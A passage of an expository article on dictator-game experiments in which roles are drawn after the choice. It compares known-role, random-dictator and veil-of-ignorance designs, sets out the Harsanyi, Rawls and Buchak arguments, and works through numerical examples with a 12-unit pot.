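# Dictator games with role uncertainty as a test of fairness preferences and the veil of ignorance

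## The dictator game and what changes when roles are drawn later

The dictator game is an economics experiment in which one participant, the dictator, divides a sum of money between themselves and another, the recipient. The recipient must accept the division and cannot bargain or retaliate. Usually the two play only once and never learn each other's identity. Economists and psychologists use the game to study how people share when nobody can make them.

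In one group of variants, participants choose the division before they know which of the two people they will be. Researchers interpret this choice as evidence of what people think is fair when they cannot favour themselves. Whether that interpretation is right depends partly on what the ordinary game measures. In the ordinary game, also called the known-role game, the dictator knows their role from the start.

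The known-role game descends from the ultimatum game, in which the recipient may reject the offer and leave both players with nothing. Proposers in ultimatum games tend to make generous offers, often half of the money, but they may do so partly to avoid rejection. In *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) removed the recipient's right to reject. They asked 161 students in a psychology class at Cornell University to divide $20 with an anonymous classmate, either by keeping $18 and giving $2 or by splitting the money equally. The equal split was chosen by 122 students (76 percent). That figure is probably too high to serve as a guide to ordinary sharing, because students who wanted to keep $14 could not do so, and the experimenters paid only eight randomly selected pairs, so a generous answer cost most of the class nothing.

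Later experimenters let dictators choose from a full range of divisions and paid everyone. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, ran dictator and ultimatum games with real and with imaginary money. With real money, the two games produced significantly different results, so the researchers concluded that fairness alone cannot explain what proposers offer in the ultimatum game. Proposers were generous partly because recipients could reject their offers, but many dictators gave money even without that risk. According to the summary in Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998), *Dictator game giving*, 79 percent of the dictators who had $10 to divide left the recipient something, 20 percent left half, and the most common gift was $3.

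Bolton and colleagues point out that "game" is a misnomer, since only one person decides anything. The recipient cannot punish a mean division or reward a kind one, so the dictator has no strategic reason to give. A dictator who cared only about their own payoff would keep all the money. When a dictator gives up $3, economists therefore infer that the dictator cares about how the money is divided as well as about their own share. They call this a distributive (or social) preference, meaning a ranking of possible divisions that takes the other person's payoff into account.

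*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled 131 studies published up to 2010 and found that dictators gave an average of 28.35 percent of the pot. Researchers still use this figure as a benchmark. For example, *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) compares it with a model's predicted gift of about 16 percent. *Gender differences in dictator giving* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) found a similar average of 31 percent among 1,161 people at a Spanish university laboratory, who each had €10 to divide.

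Relatively few dictators give the average amount. In the Spanish sample, men most often gave nothing and women most often gave half, while the averages were 25 and 35 percent. The average also changes with the wording and the options. *Taking games* (Flage, 2024) compared ordinary dictator games with versions in which the dictator takes money from the recipient instead of giving it. Recipients ended up with about 27.5 percent of the pot when dictators gave and 35.5 percent when dictators took. Zhang and Ortmann re-examined Engel's data in 2014 and found his results robust, with the important exception that giving falls when the experimenter adds an option to take money from the recipient. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026) found in online experiments that real money made people more selfish than imaginary money when the pot was £5, but not when it was £1. The 28 percent benchmark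 is therefore best read as the usual result of a particular design, with a small pot of unearned money and a choice about how much to give.

It is harder to infer a dictator's motives from the division they choose. A dictator who keeps everything may be selfish, knowing that a more equal split would be fairer but preferring the money. Or they may think the division is fair, perhaps because they feel that the experimenter gave them the money and it is theirs. Hoffman, McCabe, Shachat and Smith explored this possibility in a 1994 experiment that Bolton and colleagues describe. They presented the dictator as a seller who names a price, and in one treatment told the dictators that they had earned the role by scoring well on a current-events quiz. Dictators in that treatment gave less than dictators in the Forsythe experiment.

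In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), Cappelen, Hole and colleagues had participants produce money and then divide it. The amount each person produced depended on an investment they chose freely and a rate of return they did not choose. From the divisions, the researchers estimated both which principle of fairness each person held and how much weight that person gave to fairness relative to their own gain. Someone who believes that people should keep what they produce, and who produced most of the money, can keep most of it and still consider the division fair. An observer who assumes that fair means equal would count the same person as selfish.

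Gifts are also hard to interpret. In two of the treatments that Hoffman's group ran, the experimenter could not tell how much each dictator had left, and in one of them two thirds of the dictators left nothing. This suggests that many dictators give to avoid looking greedy. Bolton and colleagues tested this explanation directly and found no evidence for it. They attributed the disagreement between the studies to differences in the written instructions. Whichever side is right, dictators who know their role have a stake in the outcome, so the amount they give reflects both their view of fairness and their self-interest.

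### Choosing before the draw

If the experimenter draws the roles only after the division is chosen, the person choosing cannot favour their own position, because they do not have one yet. John Rawls and John Harsanyi, who did the most to develop the underlying idea, both held that this kind of ignorance makes a choice impartial, though they disagreed about what people would choose. Experimenters still use Rawls's term for it, the "veil of ignorance".

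Hörisch (2008), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, uses the example of a survey to show the appeal of asking people before they know their position. A poor person who says they want more redistribution might prefer a more equal society or might hope for a larger income. If the same person answered before learning whether they would be rich or poor, they could not be hoping to gain from a known position. Hörisch says their answer would then reflect either a preference for equality or a dislike of risk. The second possibility matters because putting a person behind a veil always means giving them a gamble as well.

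Some researchers draw roles late for practical reasons rather than to study justice. Walkowitz (2018), in *On the Validity of Probabilistic (and Cost-Saving) Incentives in Dictator Games*, lists small budgets, small laboratories, and participants who are hard to recruit, such as managers or prison inmates. If everyone decides as a dictator and a later draw picks the real dictators, 32 people yield 32 decisions, whereas the ordinary game needs 64 people. Similarly, all 1,161 participants in the Spanish experiment chose as dictators, and a draw then determined whether they received what they had kept or what someone else had given. Some of the evidence for the usual average therefore comes from people who did not know for certain that their own division would count.

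Role uncertainty covers all designs in which people choose before roles are drawn. Only some of these designs put the chooser at risk of getting the smaller share of their own division. The veil procedure does, because the experimenter carries out the division the participant chose and a fair draw decides which of its two shares the participant gets.

### A pot of 12 units

An example that Hörisch used in her laboratory shows what we can and cannot learn from such a choice. The dictator starts with 12 units, each worth one euro, and the recipient with none. The dictator may pass on any whole number of units, but the recipient gets only half of them, so if the dictator sends four, two arrive. Economists describe this loss with the price of transfer, the number of units the better-paid position gives up for each unit the worse-paid position receives. Here the price is 2.

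In what follows (8, 2) means that the dictator's position gets 8 and the recipient's position gets 2. These are some of the possible divisions:

| Units passed on | Division | Sum of payoffs | Lower payoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (12, 0) | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | (10, 1) | 11 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | (8, 2) | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | (6, 3) | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | (4, 4) | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | (2, 5) | 7 | 2 | 3 |

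Passing more than 8 units shrinks the total further and leaves the recipient with more than the dictator, so the serious options run from (12, 0) to (4, 4).

When dictators know their role, a selfish one chooses (12, 0). A dictator who wants to maximise the sum of the two payoffs, which the experimental literature calls efficiency, also chooses (12, 0), because every transfer destroys money. A dictator who follows the maximin rule chooses the division in which the worse-off person gets the most. Here that is (4, 4), even though it loses a third of the money.

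In the known-role game, a selfish dictator and an efficiency maximiser make the same choice for opposite reasons, so their behavior doesn't distinguish them. Hörisch's 36 dictators with known roles passed on an average of 1.61 of the 12 units, about 13 percent and less than half of Engel's benchmark. This might reflect selfishness that appears once giving becomes expensive, or it might equally reflect reluctance to waste money.

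When the same people choose under the veil procedure, someone who picks (8, 2) has an even chance of receiving 8 while a stranger receives 2, and an even chance of the reverse. The best choice by efficiency or maximin is the same as before, since neither criterion depends on who occupies which position. A selfish person, however, now has only a half chance of getting the better position, so they are choosing among gambles. For them, (12, 0) is a coin toss between 12 units and nothing, with an average of 6, (8, 2) is a coin toss between 8 and 2, with an average of 5, and (4, 4) is 4 units for certain.

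A selfish person who looks only at averages still picks (12, 0), but one who is risk averse may not. Risk aversion means preferring a surer payoff to a gamble with the same or a somewhat higher average, as when a householder buys insurance that costs more, on average, than it pays back. Here, the chooser gives up 2 units of average payoff to be sure of 4 units. Most risk-averse people would choose something around (10, 1) or (8, 2), and only someone with a very strong dislike of risk would choose (4, 4).

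Inequality aversion is a dislike of payoff gaps as such. An inequality-averse person objects to (12, 0) because one of two people gets everything, and still objects after the draw has given them the 12. How far they move towards (4, 4) depends on how much of the total they are willing to lose to narrow the gap. Inequality aversion is easy to confuse with risk aversion because both push the choice in this direction. We can tell them apart by imagining that there is no other person and the experimenter keeps the share the chooser does not draw. A risk-averse chooser would face the same gamble and have every reason to choose as before, but an inequality-averse chooser would no longer have a reason to move towards (4, 4), because there would be no one to be unequal to.

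Maximin and inequality aversion can also lead to different choices, though not within this pot. If (20, 5) were an option, a maximin chooser would prefer it to (4, 4) because the worse-off person gains a unit, while someone who dislikes gaps strongly enough would refuse it because it opens a gap of 15. With the original 12 units, however, both may choose (4, 4), and so may a selfish person with an extreme fear of ending up with nothing. Someone may choose (12, 0) out of concern for the total or out of a selfish taste for the gamble with the best average.

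Drawing roles after the choice therefore removes one ambiguity, the pull of a known advantage, but introduces another, the chooser's attitude to risk. When someone behind the veil gives up money to make a division more equal, it is unclear how much of that choice is a judgment about fairness and how much is a precaution against drawing the worse role.

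## Why not knowing one's role is thought to make a choice impartial

Judging impartially means disregarding what should not matter. For someone dividing money, that is mainly which share is theirs. Behind a veil of ignorance, they do not know which share is theirs. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, points out that disregarding a fact is different from not knowing it, and that the economists who introduced the device assumed the two were equivalent. This assumption let them restate an old idea about moral judgment, which Mongin traces to Adam Smith and to a diluted form of Kant's ethics, as a problem about choosing between gambles.

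### An equal chance of being anyone

The economist William Vickrey sketched the argument in a 1945 article. He imagined a person choosing which of several economies to join, knowing how each distributes income and having an equal chance of becoming any of its members. The economist John Harsanyi introduced the argument independently in 1953 to explain what makes a preference moral rather than self-interested. For Harsanyi, a person's preference for one society over another is moral if they would hold it knowing nothing about their own place, or the places of the people they love, in either.

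The argument has five steps:

1. A moral judgment about a distribution is an impartial one.
2. An impartial judgment is the one a person would make without knowing who they are in the distribution.
3. A person who does not know who they are should assume an equal chance of being each member.
4. A rational person who faces known chances chooses the option with the highest expected utility.
5. The person therefore chooses the distribution with the highest average utility.

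Step 4 relies on a result by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They showed that if someone's preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, we can assign a number, called a utility, to each outcome so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. For a society of n people with incomes x₁ to xₙ, the chooser's expected utility is

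(1/n) × [u(x₁) + u(x₂) + … + u(xₙ)]

If everyone values income as the chooser does, a chooser who is equally likely to be any member of a society has an expected utility equal to the members' average utility. A selfish chooser who maximizes expected utility would therefore rank societies exactly as a utilitarian would.

Maximising average utility does not always maximise average money. For example, a chooser dividing Hörisch's 12-unit pot might have a utility equal to the square root of their euros, so that each extra euro adds less than the one before. At even odds, (12, 0) has an expected utility of 1.73, (8, 2) has 2.12, and (4, 4) has 2.00. This chooser picks (8, 2), although its total is two euros smaller than that of (12, 0). A follower of Harsanyi maximises efficiency only if every euro adds the same utility.

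Vickrey's chooser judges each income by their own tastes, so the formula needs everyone to have the same attitude to gambles. Mongin considers this assumption hard to accept, and also doubts that a chooser who keeps their own tastes is detached enough to be impartial. In 1955 Harsanyi extended the ignorance to tastes, so that the chooser must consider being poor with the poor person's attitudes. The chooser then has to compare how satisfied different people would be, and Mongin shows that unless everyone who makes this comparison reaches the same answer, each observer ends up with their own utilitarian formula. Mongin concludes that the theorem cannot fully derive utilitarianism from impartiality.

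Step 3 is the easiest to attack. It applies the principle of insufficient reason, by which we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to think one is more likely than another. Someone could accept that impartiality requires ignorance and still deny that ignorance means equal odds. Mongin and Pivato (2018) add that Harsanyi's results do not carry over well to the theory of choice most economists prefer, in which people form their own probabilities. An experimenter avoids this problem by tossing a coin or drawing a card, which makes the odds objective.

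### Rawls and the missing odds

Rawls (1999) used the same device to argue against utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice*, a revised edition of his 1971 book. He asked what principles of justice people would agree on in an imagined "original position" behind a veil of ignorance, where they choose the ground rules for their society's main institutions. Their agreement is public, unanimous and permanent. None of them knows their class, talents, aims in life or attitude to risk, or how rich their society is, but they do know general facts about economics and psychology. They assume that they will want more rather than less of what Rawls calls primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities and income. They are not envious and take no interest in how well the others do.

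Since they all lack the same information, nobody can bargain for a special advantage, and an argument that convinces one of them convinces them all. Rawls thinks they would first secure equal basic liberties. They would then allow social and economic inequalities only where everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions and the inequalities improve the prospects of the worst off (the difference principle).

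To explain why they would choose this way, Rawls applies maximin to a single person's prospects, so that the person chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is best. He compares this to designing a society in which your enemy will assign you your place. He thinks the rule makes sense only under unusual conditions, in which the chooser has no reliable way to estimate the odds, cares little about gaining more than the guaranteed minimum, and would find some of the other options' possible outcomes almost impossible to accept.

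Rawls argues that the original position meets these conditions to a high degree. People there have no basis for calculating odds, the two principles guarantee them a satisfactory minimum, and a utilitarian society might sacrifice some people's freedom for the benefit of others. Because the agreement is permanent, they must also ask whether they could keep it if they turned out to be among the worst off. Rawls calls this the strains of commitment.

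Rawls rejects Harsanyi's calculation for two reasons. Nothing the choosers know supports equal odds, so assuming them is a roundabout way of assuming utilitarianism. And a chooser who might become anyone, with anyone's goals, has no goals of their own by which to value the outcomes. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, lists the points on which the two theories part:

| | Harsanyi | Rawls |
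|---|---|---|
| Chance of being each person | Equal | Unknown |
| Comparing outcomes across people | Everyone shares one scale of utility | People can at least tell who is worst off |
| Rule for choosing | Highest expected utility | Best worst outcome |
| Resulting principle | Highest average utility | Difference principle |

What a person would choose behind the veil depends most on the odds they assume. Rawls accepts that a chooser who assumed equal odds and had no aversion to risk would naturally choose to maximize average utility. He also accepts that with enough risk aversion, the utilitarian rule might come so close to the difference principle that the choice between them would, in practice, depend on which is simpler. The veil alone therefore does not settle what a rational person would choose behind it.

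### The objection from infinite risk aversion

When the chooser knows the odds, as in a laboratory, the case for maximin looks much weaker. If the chooser starts from (4, 4) in the 12-unit pot and can move any amount, however small, lowering the worse share by one cent raises the better share by two. A selfish chooser therefore faces a coin toss between gaining two cents and losing one. A cautious person might refuse the same toss with hundreds of euros at stake. But as the amounts shrink, the risk shrinks faster than the average gain, so anyone who maximises expected utility, with a utility that rises smoothly with money, will eventually accept. Only an infinitely risk-averse person would refuse every such toss.

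Rawls himself gives a more extreme example. One option pays nothing or n, and the other pays 1/n or 1. If n is 1,000 and payoffs are in euros, maximin selects the option that pays a tenth of a cent or €1 over the one that pays nothing or €1,000. Rawls agrees that this choice becomes irrational at some point, but replies that the difference principle is not meant for such abstract cases, since they do not arise in real economies.

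The objection holds only if the money can be divided finely. Hörisch's participants could pass on only whole units, so the smallest step away from (4, 4) towards the dictator's position meant risking 50 cents to win a euro. A strong but finite aversion to risk is enough to make someone refuse that gamble.

Rawls's main reply is that maximin rests on the unknown odds, the adequate minimum and the intolerable alternatives, and never rested on risk aversion. *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Gustafsson, 2018) reports that Rawls later explicitly denied relying on risk aversion and agreed that the argument would be very weak if it did. This answers the objection within Rawls's theory, but it does not support maximin in a laboratory, where people know the odds and the worst outcome is missing out on a few euros.

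Gustafsson doubts that the reply works even for the original position. Suppose Alice and Bob must choose between two sets of institutions. Under one, an even chance decides which of them gets a well-being of 5 and which gets 1. Under the other, both get 2. If we judge by final outcomes, the difference principle selects the second, because the worse-off person gets 2 instead of 1. Yet Alice and Bob would each expect 3 under the first. Someone behind the veil can see, without knowing the odds of being Alice, that the principle lowers their expected well-being whoever they turn out to be. Rawls favoured a version of the principle that compares people's expectations, which would favour the riskier institutions here. But the example has the same structure as a veil procedure, and it shows that the verdict can depend on whether we judge a division before or after the draw.

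Another reply is that the chooser may care about equality as well as their own payoff. Each small coin toss near (4, 4) creates a gap between the two people's payoffs. If a person's dislike of gaps grows in proportion to their size, it can outweigh the average gain at every scale, so even someone with an ordinary attitude to risk might insist on (4, 4). This is a good explanation of why a real participant might choose it, but it doesn't support Rawls's derivation, because the people in the original position care only about their own prospects. Gustafsson similarly argues that equality may feature in the principles they agree on but isn't among their reasons for agreeing. If participants already care about equality, the veil only removes the self-interest that might have hidden that concern and does not produce it.

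### Whether gambles measure welfare

Harsanyi's argument has a different weakness, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale may not measure how much good money does someone. Suppose that someone is indifferent between €4 for certain and a coin toss between €12 and nothing. On this scale, €4 is then halfway between nothing and €12. The first €4 may do this person as much good as the next €8, or every euro may do them the same good and they may simply dislike gambling.

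The economist Amartya Sen pressed this objection in the 1970s, and John Weymark developed it in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*. Greaves explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that utilities inferred from gambles rank outcomes correctly from worse to better for the person, but the theory doesn't guarantee that the distances between the numbers match the distances in welfare. If they don't, Harsanyi has shown that an impartial chooser maximises average utility, but this may not be the same as maximising average welfare. For example, if a person's welfare rises evenly with money while their utility is its square root, maximising average utility gives extra weight to the worse off, which a utilitarian would not do. Mongin and Pivato emphasise that this objection is separate from the ethical objections to utilitarianism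 itself.

Greaves replies on Harsanyi's behalf that before decision theory, "well-being" had no meaning exact enough to say that one improvement was twice as large as another, so there was no precise scale of welfare for him to get wrong. Harsanyi proposed a way to make the term exact and then showed what follows. Greaves therefore considers the dispute verbal, "a semantic storm in a teacup". Greaves accepts a related criticism, that separate people's gambles give us no common unit for adding up their utilities, so Harsanyi's theorems support at most a weighted sum.

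The reply may justify Harsanyi's use of the word "utilitarian", but it helps an experimenter less, who still has to distinguish participants who think money does more good in the worse position from those who are just being cautious. When the pot is €12, caution is the more plausible explanation, because hardly anyone's needs change between the first euro and the twelfth.

### Buchak's middle position

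Harsanyi's argument and the infinite-risk-aversion objection both depend on the assumption that rational people maximise expected utility. Buchak argues that a rational person may instead give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities. Her theory calculates the value of a gamble by starting with the utility of its worst outcome, since the person is sure to do at least that well, and adding each improvement above it, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting that improvement. If r(p) = p, the result is expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a probability of 80 percent has a weight of only 0.64.

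Buchak gives the example of leaving a dull job, worth a utility of 4, for a start-up. The start-up has a 20 percent chance of bringing a utility of 1, a 50 percent chance of 4, a 29 percent chance of 6 and a 1 percent chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so an expected-utility maximiser would slightly prefer to leave. With the risk function r(p) = p², the start-up's value is 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.10, and the person stays. The same numbers can describe a society in which 20 percent of people have a utility of 1, 50 percent have 4, and so on. Someone behind the veil with this attitude to risk would prefer a society in which everyone has 4.

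People's attitudes to risk differ, so Buchak needs a reason to assign everyone behind the veil the same attitude. She draws that reason from how we choose for others. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt their shoulder, and you cannot tell whether it is a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle slightly. You might gamble on heat for yourself, but you should use ice on your acquaintance unless you know they would take the risk. Buchak generalises that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose as if they had the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

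This rule, combined with equal odds and a shared scale of utility, leads to what Buchak calls relative prioritarianism. A benefit to someone worse off counts for more than the same benefit to someone better off, but a large enough gain for the better off can still justify a small loss for the worse off. Applying Buchak's formula to the 12-unit pot gives a result far from Harsanyi's. With two equally likely positions and r(p) = p², the worse share gets three quarters of the weight. If we treat euros as utilities, (12, 0) is then worth 3, (8, 2) is worth 3.5 and (4, 4) is worth 4. This chooser takes the equal split with only ordinary caution and no concern for equality. The claim that only an infinitely risk-averse person would do so is therefore true only of people who maximise expected utility.

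Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argues that the assumption of equal odds and a further hypothesis behind Buchak's defence are both untenable. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020), Nebel argues that when the consequences of a policy are uncertain, her method recommends some choices that go against the unanimous preferences of rational individuals and some that guarantee a worse distribution. Even if Buchak is right, a laboratory choice does not directly reveal her principle, because participants use their own attitude to risk instead of the cautious one that she thinks we owe to strangers.

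### The veil a laboratory can produce

Leong (2014), in *The Prince and the Pauper*, calls Rawls's veil thick, because people behind it neither know nor use probabilities, and Harsanyi's thin, because people behind it know the odds and are ignorant only of their position. Leong notes that, by this definition, paid experiments test the thin veil. Hörisch's participants, for instance, knew the odds of the draw and their own tastes, values and place in society, none of which Rawls's parties know. They also divided a fixed sum between two people, whereas Rawls says that social justice is not a matter of allocating amounts of something among given individuals at will.

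Leong tried to thicken the veil with an unpaid questionnaire. The 195 respondents imagined being one of two identical twins, separated at birth, one rich and one poor, who get the chance to swap places. Sixty percent considered the swap fair when they did not know which twin they were, compared with 16 percent when they knew they were the rich twin and 72 percent when they knew they were the poor one.

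The questionnaire provides less evidence on how a thick veil differs from a thin one, because Leong asked about dividing the rich twin's $1 million only when respondents knew the odds. At even odds, 34 percent chose an equal split, 40 percent gave the poor twin $800,000 and 22 percent gave the rich twin $800,000. For a selfish chooser the two unequal divisions are the same gamble, so the difference between 40 and 22 percent suggests that respondents also cared about which twin got the money.

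An experimenter who calls a choice under the veil procedure impartial is therefore relying on several premises:

1. A person who cannot tell which share will be theirs judges as impartially as someone who knows and sets the knowledge aside.
2. Participants understand that the draw is fair and act on even odds, without counting on good luck.
3. Giving the chooser an equal chance of each position is a suitable way to give both people's interests equal weight.
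4. A given sum is worth as much to the stranger as to the chooser. The chooser applies their own tastes to both positions, as in Vickrey's version.
5. Participants weigh gambles by a rule that the experimenter has identified, usually expected utility. If they follow Buchak's rule instead, an experimenter could mistake ordinary caution for extreme risk aversion or a concern for equality.
6. The chooser's attitude to risk either belongs in a judgment of fairness, as it does for Harsanyi, or is something that the experimenter can measure and remove.
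7. If someone accepts a trade-off between their own possible payoffs, they would also accept it between two people. Buchak cites evidence against this: people are less willing to let the worst-off person lose so that the best-off person can gain than they are to take the equivalent gamble for themselves.

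## Choosing how roles are drawn

All seven premises concern a chooser who might receive either share of their own division. In many experiments with role uncertainty, nobody is in that position. Everyone chooses before the draw, but a participant's division counts only if they become the dictator, and they then receive the dictator's share.

Researchers use the same label for different designs, so the label alone doesn't reliably identify the design. *Does a veil of ignorance trigger the inner Kantian in us?* (Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) uses "veil of ignorance" for a design in which choosers can never receive the recipient's share of their own division. *Standard vs random dictator games* (Mesa-Vázquez, Rodriguez-Lara and Urbano, 2021) calls that design "role uncertainty" and keeps "veil of ignorance" for experiments in which the chooser might receive either share. Calling the first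 design the random-dictator procedure and the second the veil procedure avoids this ambiguity.

### Who can receive the smaller share

Suppose Anna and Ben each choose a division of the 12-unit pot. Anna picks (8, 2) and Ben picks (12, 0). Under the random-dictator procedure, a fair draw makes one of them the dictator, and the experimenter carries out that person's division:

| Result of the draw | Division carried out | Anna gets | Ben gets |
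|---|---|---|---|
| Anna is the dictator | Anna's (8, 2) | 8 | 2 |
| Ben is the dictator | Ben's (12, 0) | 0 | 12 |

Anna may end up with nothing, but only because of Ben's choice, and in that case she would also have gotten nothing if she had picked (12, 0) or (4, 4). The 2 units she assigned to the recipient can go only to Ben.

Under the veil procedure, only Anna chooses, and the draw decides which position she takes:

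| Result of the draw | Division carried out | Anna gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna takes the dictator's position | Anna's (8, 2) | 8 | 2 |
| Anna takes the recipient's position | Anna's (8, 2) | 2 | 8 |

Now Anna may receive the 2 units herself, so whatever she passes on insures her against drawing the worse position, unlike under the random-dictator procedure.

A statement such as "you have an even chance of either role" is true of both procedures, so participants can easily mistake one for the other. Experimenters should tell participants outright whether they could receive the smaller share of the division they choose.

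### Getting a choice from everyone

In the veil procedure above, Ben contributes no data. Some experimenters want a choice from both people, so they add a draw. One draw picks whose division counts, and another assigns the positions within it. With the same choices as before, this mixed design has four equally likely results:

| Whose division counts | Anna's position | Anna gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|
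| Anna's (8, 2) | Dictator's | 8 | 2 |
| Anna's (8, 2) | Recipient's | 2 | 8 |
| Ben's (12, 0) | Dictator's | 12 | 0 |
| Ben's (12, 0) | Recipient's | 0 | 12 |

Anna can affect only the top two rows, which are the same as the veil procedure. If she cares only about who ends up with how much, she should choose as she would there. This design yields more data, but her choice counts only half the time, which may lead some people to choose differently.

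Hörisch avoided this problem by matching participants across her treatments, so she could carry out every choice and the only random draw was for positions.

Another way to carry out every choice is to make everyone both a dictator and a recipient, so that each person earns the sum of what they keep and what they receive. *Playing a Game or Making a Decision?* (Greiff, Ackermann and Murphy, 2018) discusses such designs. If two people are each other's recipients, they are playing a strategic game. Suppose each can choose between (100, 50) and (85, 85), where the first number is what they keep. Both get 170 if both choose the equal division and 150 if both choose the unequal one, yet each earns 15 more by choosing the unequal one, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a generous choice may reflect what someone expects from their partner as much as what they think is fair.

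Some experimenters arrange participants in a ring instead, so that A divides money with B, B with C, and C with A. Nobody can then repay the person who gave to them, although A may still be more generous with B if A expects C to be generous.

How the experimenter displays the choice also affects what people choose. When Greiff and colleagues showed people the same two-way game once as a list of divisions and once as a table of combined payoffs, the rank correlation between their two generosity scores was only 0.41. Listing the divisions produced choices closer to those in ordinary allocation tasks, so it is the safer display for measuring preferences rather than expectations.

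### What inequality aversion predicts for each procedure

To work out how much the procedure should matter, we need a model of what people care about. Experimenters often use the one that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. In a pair, a person who gets x while the other gets y has the utility

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

α is the dislike of being behind and β is the dislike of being ahead. Only one of the two subtractions applies at a time, so someone 6 units ahead loses 6β and someone 6 units behind loses 6α. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so α is at least as large as β. They also assume that β is less than 1, because otherwise a person would destroy their own money to stop being ahead.

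In the 12-unit pot, every 2 units passed on add 1 unit to the worse position and shrink the gap by 3, until the division reaches (4, 4). We therefore need to know when passing on 2 units is worthwhile for a risk-neutral person, who values a gamble at the average of its possible utilities.

A dictator who knows their role loses 2 units by passing them on and is spared 3β of discomfort. Passing them on is worthwhile if 3β > 2, so β must exceed 2/3.

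Under the random-dictator procedure, the chooser is the dictator half the time, and the calculation is then the same. Otherwise the partner's division counts, and the chooser's decision has no effect. The average gain is (3β − 2)/2, which is positive under the same condition, β > 2/3.

**Veil procedure.** Half the time the chooser has the better position, loses 2 units and is spared 3β. The other half of the time they have the worse position, gain 1 unit and are spared 3α. The average gain is

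½(3β − 2) + ½(3α + 1) = 1.5(α + β) − 0.5

This is positive if α + β > 1/3.

A person with α = β = 0.3 falls between these thresholds. The table gives this person's utility from three divisions, assuming in the random-dictator column that the partner keeps everything:

| Division chosen | Known role | Random-dictator procedure | Veil procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 0) | 8.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| (8, 2) | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
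| (4, 4) | 4.0 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

The same person keeps everything as a dictator and splits equally behind the veil, even though their attitude to fairness has not changed. Passing on 2 units costs a known dictator 2 units but costs someone behind the veil only half a unit on average. An experimenter who concluded from the two choices that the veil had made this person fairer would be wrong.

The thresholds depend on the price of transfer, p. β must exceed p/(p + 1) in the known-role game and the random-dictator procedure, and α + β must exceed (p − 1)/(p + 1) in the veil procedure. Walkowitz gives 0, 0.25 and 0.6 as typical values of β. All three are below 2/3, so people with these values would share nothing as known dictators in the 12-unit pot. Behind the veil, all but those with a β of 0 would split equally, because their α is at least as large as their β.

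The model is too crude to predict exact amounts. Because every step towards (4, 4) has the same gains and losses, it predicts that people give either enough for equality or nothing, unless they are exactly at the threshold. Its prediction that known-role and random-dictator choices should match is much more general, and follows from any theory in which people judge each possible result by its final payoffs. The chooser can't change the partner's half of the draw, and improving one half of a gamble while leaving the other alone makes the whole gamble better. This is true even for people who are risk-averse or who give extra weight to bad outcomes, as Buchak's theory allows.

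In Fehr and Schmidt's model, with a price of 1, people give half if their β is above 1/2, both as known dictators and under the random-dictator procedure. Walkowitz derives a different prediction from the model. With a pot of €10, he expects someone whose β is 0.6 to give half as a known dictator and nothing under the random-dictator procedure, because the dislike of being ahead matters less when the choice might not affect the recipient. But the chooser's own money is also at stake only half the time, which cancels that effect.

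### Known roles against the random-dictator procedure

In experiments, people were usually more generous under the random-dictator procedure than when they knew their roles. Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2011), in *The role of role uncertainty in modified dictator games*, offered participants a selfish option and two options that cost the chooser money, one that increased the total and one that reduced it. When participants knew their roles, 69 percent of choices were selfish, about 20 percent increased the total and 11 percent reduced it. With role uncertainty, 64 percent of choices increased the total and only 1 percent reduced it.

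The procedure also changed how the researchers classified participants' preferences. Under role uncertainty, 74 percent appeared to be maximising the total payoff, compared with 21 percent when roles were known. Confusion could explain the difference, since someone who mistook the random-dictator procedure for the veil procedure would have a selfish reason to share. Iriberri and Rey-Biel therefore tested participants' understanding before the game. Although 93 percent understood how the payments worked, the option that increased the total was still the most popular.

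Walkowitz compared six versions of a €10 dictator game in Cologne, with 32 dictators in each. These are the average gifts:

| Version | Chance that the choice affects the chooser's pay | Average gift |
|---|---|---|
| Known role, everyone paid | 1 | €1.69 |
| Known role, half the dictators have no recipient | 1 | €2.06 |
| Known role, half the pairs paid | 1/2 | €1.47 |
| Known role, one of two decisions paid | 1/2 | €1.63 and €1.81 |
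| Random-dictator procedure | 1/2 | €2.81 |
| Random-dictator procedure, one of two decisions paid | 1/4 | €2.63 and €2.75 |

Only the plain random-dictator procedure differed significantly from the known-role game at the 5 percent level. Under it, 31 percent of people gave nothing, compared with 47 percent in the known-role game, and 28 percent gave at least half, compared with 16 percent. This result is weaker than it looks in the table, because all 32 people in that version attended the same session, and something about that session could have affected them all.

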